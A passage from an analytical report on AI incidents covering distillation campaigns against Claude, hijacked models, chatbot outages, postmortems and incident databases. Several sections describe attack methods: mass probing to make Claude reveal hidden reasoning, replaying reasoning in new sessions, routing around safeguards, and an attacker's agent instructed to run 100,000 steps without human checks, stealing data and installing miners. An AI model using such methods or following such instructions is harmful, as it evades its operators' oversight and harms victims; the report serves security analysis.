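| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
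| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and Anthropic accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company. Only the government lists StepFun, and only Anthropic lists Xiaomi and SenseTime.

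These totals are much higher than Anthropic's earlier ones. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted 16 million exchanges by three companies through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That count can include at most 29 million of the later 151 million. The other 122 million would take about 41 days even at the campaign's peak of about 3 million a day. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Anthropic missed a good part of the traffic in its June count. Some of the growth since February may therefore be due to better detection.

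Not every exchange was a stolen training example, also. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and engineering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Some of those requests contained other companies' internal code and working passwords, so forwarding them exposed customers' secrets to a third party.

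Even allowing generously for this, the totals are far larger than any in the experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a student on 10,000 answers. But nobody outside Anthropic can check them, because only Anthropic has the logs. It is also both the victim and a competitor of the firms it accuses. Attribution is also difficult when several companies use the same proxies. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

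Other American developers have reported less. In February 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba is about 1,500 times larger than Google's, but Google's covers a single campaign, and the gap could reflect what each company looked for.

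### Whether the copying is theft

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that the country's AI came from technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies or the account of how they routed their requests. In February, TechInformed had also reported that none of the three companies Anthropic named had answered publicly.

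The fullest defence came from Tian Feng, a Chinese industry expert and former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. In June, he told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is a standard technique across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

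Anthropic does not dispute that distillation is legitimate. It objects to the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, and to breaches of its terms of service. Using a stolen card is a crime anywhere, but training on answers somebody paid for is less clearly theft, since the owner still has the model and the buyer has broken a contract. This matters for the statistics because a count of "stolen" exchanges includes ones that a company paid for in full under a false name.

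### Hijacked models and stolen keys

Some attackers want to use a model without paying for it. Companies that run their own models sometimes leave them open to the internet. Programs that use a commercial model identify themselves with a secret key, and anyone can use that key if it leaks. Security researchers call the theft of such access "LLMjacking".

The security company Symantec measured the demand for exposed AI models with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. One attacker's AI agent sent the decoy its full instructions, and the owner of a real model would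 have paid for the computation. The instructions told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, looking for new targets, stealing data and installing cryptocurrency miners.

A decoy provides good evidence that people are looking for exposed models, because it has no legitimate users and almost every request is suspect. But it can't show how many real models they find, and it would miss a spy targeting one company, because it attracts only attackers who search indiscriminately. Evidence of real losses so far comes only from single cases. Anthropic describes criminals who stole one organisation's key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A spending alert might have ended the misuse within days.

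### How often chat services go down

Outages are easier to count than thefts because users notice them. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI posted on their status pages up to August 2024. The table covers five of the eight services they studied. An API is the interface through which other companies' programs use a model.

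| Service | Time between incidents: median | Mean | Time to resolve: median | Mean | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 2.0 days | 4.0 days | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 99.66% |
| Claude | 1.7 days | 4.8 days | 0.9 hours | 3.2 hours | 99.84% |
| OpenAI's API | 2.0 days | 5.6 days | 1.2 hours | 2.6 hours | 99.82% |
| Anthropic's API | 2.1 days | 5.2 days | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 99.92% |
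| Character.AI | 3.9 days | 8.7 days | 1.0 hour | 4.0 hours | 99.59% |

An availability of 99.66% amounts to about 30 hours of downtime a year. The means are well above the medians because incidents come in clusters and a few last a very long time. Between 6% and 8% of each provider's incidents took more than a day to resolve.

ChatGPT had 157 incidents in 565 days, or one every 3.6 days, and Claude had 90 in 418 days, or one every 4.6. By this count, and by the means, ChatGPT fails more often than Claude. Chu and colleagues conclude the opposite, which is true of the medians. The count is the better guide to how many incidents a customer can expect in a year.

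The availability figures also depend on how the operators count partial outages, which affect a small fraction of users. They count each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. Without this weighting, ChatGPT's availability would be about 99.36% and Claude's about 99.50%. The weighting reduces Claude's reported downtime by a factor of three because nearly all its outages were partial. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) also states that its availability figures are averages over all models, customers and types of error. A customer who depends on one model may have much lower availability than the average.

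On April 10, 2024, users began reporting trouble with ChatGPT at about 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the problem solved at 20:56. Finding the cause took 90% of the three hours OpenAI worked on the outage. That was not typical, since on average the engineers spent longer on repairing a fault and on checking the repair than on finding it.

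Only 6% of the reports led to a published postmortem, so readers can learn very little from status pages about why services fail. Operators' internal records are a better source. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents at a large provider into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. People who classified the incidents separately agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Outsiders could not repeat the classification because they don't have the records.

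### Whether reliability got worse in 2026

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of four large AI apps in the United States by Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector. The apps had six "disruption days" in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The analysis used 3.7 million user reports over 471 days, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, which lists rapid growth and failures at cloud providers among the causes.

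A disruption day is a day when a service gets more than ten times its own median number of reports. A growing service reaches that threshold more easily as it gains users. If the median covers all 471 days and the number of users triples in that time, an ordinary day near the end brings about three times as many reports as one near the start, so a much smaller fault can cause a disruption day. Ookla's count is good evidence that more people had trouble, but it overstates how much less reliable the services became.

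Downtime is a better measure of that. In September 2026, Notebookcheck (2026) reported that over the previous 90 days ChatGPT had been down for 8 hours (0.37% of the time) and Claude for 13 hours (0.60%). In the earlier data, the figures were 0.34% for ChatGPT and 0.16% for Claude. If the two sources count partial outages the same way, ChatGPT was about as reliable as two years earlier, while Claude was down nearly four times as much.

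Incident counts are the hardest figures to compare across companies, because a company that posts every small fault looks worse than one that posts nothing. Tomas (2026), whose company sells outage alerts, found that Anthropic posted 55 incidents in February 2026, which took an average of 307 minutes to resolve. That adds up to 281 hours, or 42% of the month, but the total overstates how long Claude was down, since many incidents affect a single model or feature and several can overlap. xAI, the maker of Grok, posted no incidents that month.

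### Outages at several providers at once

A customer can protect itself by keeping a second provider in reserve, as long as the two don't fail together. Services from the same company often do. In Chu and colleagues' data, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services.

The study found no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested that customers use one provider as a backup for another. Its data leave some doubt about that finding. ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days, but on 24% of the days when Claude had one. The 24% figure is based on only seven shared days, and both services fail more on weekdays, which would account for part of the excess. Outages could still be linked, because users leaving a failed provider can overload another, and some providers rent computers from the same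 cloud companies.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time on September 3, 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). For a customer of one, a backup subscription to another might have been little help that day. Notebookcheck said that two subscriptions help only if they depend on different underlying systems, and recommended keeping a small model on the customer's own machine for emergencies. One such event in several years of records is too little to estimate a rate, but it is enough to show that the chance of two providers being down together can't be calculated by multiplying their downtimes as if they were independent.

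### Failing chips

The best-known hardware record is Meta's log from training its Llama 3 model, published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 graphics chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty chips caused 148 interruptions, failures of the chips' memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54.

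The individual chips were quite reliable. The run used about 21 million chip-hours, so there was one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years of work by one chip. The trouble comes from the numbers, since one fault anywhere stops the whole run:

time between interruptions = time between faults per chip ÷ number of chips

At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Operators deal with this by saving the model's state often and restarting quickly. Meta still kept its run productive more than 90% of the time. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Wan, Liu and colleagues reported 97% productive time for a three-month run on 9,600 chips.

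Other operators' logs are hard to compare with Meta's because they cover different machines and jobs. Chu and colleagues cite a study of language-model training in which failures occurred about nine hours apart. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui, Patke and colleagues analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, but other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. An operator that changes hardware therefore has to measure the failure rates again.

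All these logs record faults that stop a job much more reliably than faults that don't. Meta attributed only six of the 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. That count includes only the cases someone detected, and it would omit a wrong number that slightly altered the weights without stopping the job.

### Incident databases

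Two public collections are meant to cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, accepts news articles and other public reports from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The OECD says the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

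The AI Incident Database has sorted 988 of its incidents by type of risk. The largest specific category is lack of capability or robustness, with 253, followed by fraud and scams with 193. Privacy and security together account for 76, including both leaks of personal data and attacks on AI systems. Editors classified 560 of the incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional.

An incident enters the collection only if somebody writes about it, so these counts do not show that AI systems fail by themselves three times as often as people attack them. A driverless car that hits a dog makes the news, whereas a company that finds its model copied may prefer to keep quiet. The expected number of entries is the number of failures multiplied by the share that gets public attention. If failures fell by half while that share tripled, the count would rise by 50%. The three companies in the outage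 study alone posted 542 incident reports, more than half as many as the database has classified for all AI systems.

Classification also adds noise. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) records an outage in which nobody reported physical harm. A month later, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) labelled a shorter outage an "AI Incident". The automatic explanation lists disruption of critical infrastructure as a criterion and states that Claude is not critical infrastructure, but applies the label anyway. If OECD's monitor treated every outage this way, outages would soon outnumber all its other entries. They don't, because newspapers report only the big ones.

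Causes are even harder to establish. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, had experts infer the technical causes of about the first 12% of the database's incidents from press reports and similar cases. The experts marked each judgement as "known" or "potential", and used the two labels about equally often. The collections are most useful as lists of things that have happened at least once. Someone designing a translation service can look up how earlier ones failed, whether or not the list is a fair sample.

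### What companies have to report

Aviation has good statistics because the law requires accident reports. Pittaras and McGregor noted in 2023 that AI had no such requirement, but some AI companies now have to report incidents. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, which is one reason the evidence on driverless cars is better than on most other AI systems. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026.

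These duties cover few of the incidents in this section. The EU's definition requires death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. Under the California law, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. An ordinary outage, a hijacked model or 151 million exchanges through fake accounts would not normally qualify. The public also won't see most of what companies do report, though California is due to publish anonymous summaries starting in 2027.

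### Real attackers and laboratory attackers

The experiments on attacks used gradients, carefully altered memory and networks trained for the purpose. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, some of them from industry, argued that people who attack deployed systems use simpler methods, because those work. One of their case studies examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector with crude tricks such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. They urged other researchers to consider the resources an attack requires, since an attacker will choose the least demanding one that succeeds.

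Much of the evidence from 2026 still supports them. Visitors to Symantec's decoy looked for unprotected access and tried stolen keys, and the copying campaigns relied on false identities and bought accounts. The evidence also supports the argument about cost. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it considered them less protected.

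The best-funded attackers, however, no longer rely only on simple methods. Anthropic reports that one company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. Researchers run this kind of adaptive attack in laboratories, but the company did it without using gradients. DeepSeek and Moonshot also recovered hidden reasoning by replaying it in a new session, a method closely related to one that Panfilov and colleagues published in August 2026. Anthropic dates the two companies' campaigns to between May and July, so they appear to have used their method before the researchers published theirs.

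AI is also making it easier for attackers to keep trying. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. In 2022, each round would have taken skilled people many hours, the sort of effort that Apruzzese and colleagues expected to deter attackers.

None of these records contains a real attack that used gradients, flipped bits in a chip's memory or fed a model inputs designed to exhaust its computing resources. This is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare than it seems, because they may be harder to notice. If there were five simple attacks for every sophisticated one, and defenders caught half of the simple ones but only a twentieth of the sophisticated ones, the records would contain 50 simple attacks for each sophisticated one. An operator with limited time should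 still begin with leaked keys and exposed servers, since attackers are certainly trying those.

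## Investigations of single failures

Incident records show how often services fail but seldom why. Investigators have to reconstruct a single failure to find out what started it and how it got past the tests. For AI services, the investigator is usually the company that ran the system, which has the logs but also an interest in protecting its reputation.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that ran the models.

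On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users could get poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

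The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

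The history of the third bug goes back to at least December 2024, when engineers discovered that the most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration on TPUs. They installed a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. In 16 bits, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to 0.4004, so a 16-bit step can treat two tokens as tied when a 32-bit step ranks one higher. On August 26, Anthropic deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround.

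The workaround had also been hiding a different, unknown fault. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

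Anthropic's usual checks missed all three bugs. Before a full release, the company runs benchmarks, has engineers try the system and deploys it to a small group. It did not run its quality tests continuously on the live service, where the routing error occurred. A small fault is hard to measure even there. Suppose a misrouted request has a 60% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 points, and distinguishing that drop from chance would take at least half a million test questions before the fault began and as many after. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, and about 1,250 questions each time would be enough. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, which makes the drop in a test score even smaller.

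From August 26 to September 2, all three bugs were active at once. Engineers looking for a single cause faced complaints about several models, with symptoms ranging from foreign characters to vaguely worse code. Fixing any one bug would have left many complaints unresolved. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody connected the jump with that day's traffic change, because such changes were routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they had few bad answers to examine.

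Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one after finding that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised more sensitive quality tests that would run continuously on the live service. Engineers could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, so it is uncertain how many people it affected.

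### Three changes to Claude Code

Similar complaints arrived in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, again found three causes, this time in the coding product rather than in the servers that ran the model.

The earliest began on March 4, when Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Engineers therefore knew roughly how much quality would drop but misjudged how much users would mind. Anthropic added notices to explain the setting, but most people stayed on the default. The company reversed the decision on April 7. It is debatable whether this was a malfunction, since the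 software worked as intended throughout, but users who missed the notices could hardly have distinguished it from one.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for its previous edits. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning from an idle session once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it had, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers' usage allowances run out faster, because the service repeatedly had to reprocess text that would otherwise have been in temporary storage.

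This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

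The last change came on April 16, alongside a new model that tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a standing instruction to keep text between tool calls to at most 25 words and final answers to at most 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

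The timing made the pattern hard to understand. A user whose sessions improved on April 10, when Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug, could have seen them get worse again six days later for an unrelated reason, and might well have concluded that the fix had failed.

Anthropic's record since its September promises is mixed. In the spring it could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected, which suggests that it had become better at checking them. But at first it still could not reproduce the problems users reported, either in its quality tests or in internal use. The new measures deal with the product itself. Anthropic now requires more staff to use the same version as customers, runs a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the standing instructions, and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

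### An oversized file at Cloudflare

A failure can also start in a company that has nothing to do with the language model. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and the company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits on which it bases its estimate. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

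Cloudflare (2025) explains that on November 18, 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. The query that produced a file of features for the company's traffic software did not specify which part of the database to search, so under the wider permissions it began to return duplicate entries. The software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, and it crashed when the duplicates pushed the file past that limit.

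The figures in Cloudflare's account are not quite consistent. Cloudflare writes that the duplicates more than doubled the list, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the list more than tripled or the file normally contained more features than the model used.

The same file caused different failures in two versions of Cloudflare's traffic software. Cloudflare was moving customers from the old version to the new one, and visitors to sites on the new version got error pages. The old version kept running and reported no error, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away real people. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

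An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They were updating the database in stages, so the file, which was regenerated every five minutes, was good or bad depending on which part of the database was used. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare had recently faced very large floods of hostile traffic and suspected another. Its status page, which is hosted on entirely separate systems, then went down, and some engineers took this as a sign of an attack, but it turned out to be a coincidence.

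Engineers stopped the bad file at 14:24 and had an older version in place by 14:30, but full recovery took until 17:06. The recovery itself caused some of the delay because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard. Earlier, the company's debugging tools had slowed the network by using a lot of computing power to record details of each error.

Cloudflare changed the database in stages, a standard precaution, but the feature file reached the whole network within minutes. The file was designed to spread that fast because bots change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare also trusted the file because its own systems had written it. The company now plans to check such files as strictly as customer data, add switches that can turn off a feature everywhere at once, and stop error reports from using up resources.

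### A common cause that several accounts confirm

During the same hours, people could not open ChatGPT's website. OpenAI (2025) reported errors on its sites from about 11:30 to 14:40 UTC and attributed them to a faulty configuration at an outside network provider. OpenAI did not name the provider, but the times match those of the Cloudflare outage, and ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected by it.

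This is good evidence of a common-cause failure, because the company at fault, a customer and an outside observer gave accounts that agree. It also shows that a rival's service can fail to be an independent backup. OpenAI's models, API and phone apps kept working throughout, so for someone who used ChatGPT in a browser, the phone app was a better backup that morning than a rival's website might have been.

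A customer who wants a reliable backup therefore has to compare everything between the user and each model, including the network, the login system and the data centre. Suppliers do not always publish enough information to make that comparison. OpenAI's customers, for example, could not have worked out from its write-up alone which provider their backup should avoid.

### Three chat services down on the same morning

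The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026 are much harder to explain. The times below are Pacific.

| Service | Start | End | Cause that the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | About 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| Claude | 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 7:43 | 8:17, with further errors later | A routing error |

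Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives most of these details and notes that no public information confirms a shared cause. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not disclose what went wrong in Memphis. But it also apologized to "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that rent its machines.

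Anthropic is one of those companies, and it announced the arrangement in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceXAI has two large sites in Memphis. Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of the smaller one, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The larger one serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

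The timing is also evidence that the Memphis site was involved. Given how often Anthropic posted incidents in February 2026, the chance that one would begin within four minutes of a given outage elsewhere is about 1%. That makes coincidence doubtful, but with many outages a year at several companies, some will overlap by chance, and people investigate only the overlaps they notice. Anthropic also rents computers from other suppliers, so losing one site would probably cause errors on some requests rather than a complete outage. Claude's errors were partial, which fits this explanation, but many other faults would also cause partial errors.

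Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status messages, shows that within 15 minutes of its first notice the company announced it had identified the cause. Anthropic could therefore say what caused the errors, but it did not do so in any of the messages. Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether Memphis was involved and did not immediately respond to the site's questions.

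The evidence connecting ChatGPT's failure to the other two is weak. It began more than an hour after the others, and OpenAI attributed it to a routing error. Users who left Claude and Grok may have added to the load on ChatGPT, but a surge of visitors does not by itself cause a routing error. Some people also suspected Cloudflare, which told ITPro that its services were operating normally. It seems most likely that Claude and Grok failed together and that ChatGPT's failure was separate.

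Public records of the event are already unreliable. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an entry that an AI system wrote for the organisation's incident monitor, gives the wrong year for the outages, dating them to June 3, 2024. It also suggests a link to Microsoft's cloud service and lists Cursor among the services that failed. Cursor's failure would be a useful clue because Cursor uses the Memphis site, but an entry with the wrong year is weak evidence that Cursor failed.

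### Driverless cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

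Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. The procedure dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller power cuts.

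A hypothetical example shows why those smaller power cuts gave little warning. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help in 1% of minutes. If the cars ask independently, about ten requests arrive each minute and almost never more than 20, so a team that can answer 20 a minute keeps up. If a power cut makes one car in five ask within the same minute, the team has 200 requests and needs ten minutes to clear them, even if no more arrive. Testing one car at a dark junction would never reveal the problem, because each car behaves correctly and the team is overloaded only when many cars ask at once.

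Waiting cars also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, drew attention to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. A car without a connection can't reach a remote worker. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention the network disruption, and nothing published shows how much lost connections contributed. The cause matters because hiring more remote workers would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car that has lost its connection.

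During the power cut, Waymo suspended the service and sent the cars back to their depots in groups. Afterwards it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters. The software change should help whether the trouble was a backlog or a lost connection, but if cars request help less often, fewer of their mistakes will be corrected.

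Several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway. This was the opposite of the error in San Francisco, where the cars had waited when they could have gone. The two events may be unrelated, but a company that tunes its cars to hesitate less after a failure like the one in San Francisco has to check that it is not making them more likely to drive where they should stop.

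### Routine changes and failed safeguards

Most of these failures began with something an operator did on purpose, usually to make a system faster, cheaper or safer. OpenAI described two such outages in its own write-ups. In one, it changed its traffic routing and sent far more visitors than intended to a small part of its capacity, so some users could not reach ChatGPT's website for about 40 minutes. In the other, an update was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, and logins, conversations and image generation failed during two separate periods that night.

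This pattern may partly reflect how people investigate. An engineer who finds a fault looks first at what changed just before it, and companies keep good records of changes. A fault that built up slowly, or that needed an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, is harder to trace and so less likely to appear in a published account. Still, several of these failures stopped when engineers reversed the change, which is fairly strong evidence that the change was at least a necessary part of the cause.

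Safeguards also failed or caused trouble themselves. On July 23, 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in one region. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks disrupted the network again. Full recovery took another three hours (OpenAI, 2026). The sudden return of legitimate traffic, which can resemble an attack, may have triggered the protection. Waymo's requests for confirmation and Anthropic's workaround were also precautions, and both worked until conditions changed.

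Misleading symptoms wasted the most time. Cloudflare's engineers spent part of their two hours looking for an attacker. During an OpenAI outage on June 2 (OpenAI, 2026), Codex customers received an error code that normally means the customer has sent too many requests. They had done nothing wrong, but many would have checked their own software first.

How long a failure lasted depended heavily on whether it produced error messages.

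| Failure | What alerted the operator | Time until the main fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare's oversized file | Automated test | 3 hours |
| Claude Code's word limits | Broader tests during an investigation | 4 days |
| Claude's foreign characters | Users' complaints | 8 days |
| Claude's token-selection bug | Users' complaints | 9 to 17 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Users' complaints | 15 days |
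| Claude's misrouted requests | Users' complaints | 30 days |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | Users' complaints | 34 days |

Cloudflare's monitoring detected the failure within minutes because a crashed server returns an error that software can count. Anthropic learned of most of its problems from complaints, since a slightly worse answer looks like any other, and in both years it had trouble at first distinguishing those complaints from the usual ones. Urgency also explains part of the gap, because a company will assign more people to a total outage than to a possible decline in quality.

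### What operators leave out

Companies decide whether to publish an investigation and what to put in it. Postmortems are rare, and Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it does not typically share so much technical detail. A company has little reason to announce a silent failure that it finds before its customers do, so the failures that outsiders can study in depth are mostly those that customers had already complained about in public.

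Published accounts can also be accurate but flattering. Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during the power cut. It did not report how many cars got stuck, how long they waited or how many requests for help went unanswered, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. Anthropic was more forthcoming in 2025, when it gave the share of requests that its routing error affected on each platform, but its 2026 account gives no such shares for any of the three changes.

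Outsiders can check some claims. Anyone could see that Cloudflare's customers were offline, and other companies independently recorded the times. But only Anthropic can confirm its 2025 statement, made in response to users' suspicions, that it never reduces a model's quality to cope with heavy demand. The company explained in detail how each of the three bugs worked, including code, which makes its account more credible than a bare denial but does not rule out other bugs.

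### Causes that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight makes the cause of a failure seem easier to spot than it was. Anyone who reads Cloudflare's postmortem can see that the query lacked one condition, but before November 18 the query worked, and it was one line among a great many. Other queries at Cloudflare may rest on equally fragile assumptions and never cause harm. An investigation that starts from a failure covers only the assumption that failed, so it can't show how often similar assumptions are safe.

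Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code changes that had introduced the deleted-reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code to read, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the models were given changes already known to be faulty, and in ordinary use nearly every change is sound. If one change in 1,000 contained a bug like this, and a reviewer caught 90% of such bugs but also flagged 5% of sound changes, engineers would face about 55 false alarms for every bug caught. They might soon start to ignore the alarms.

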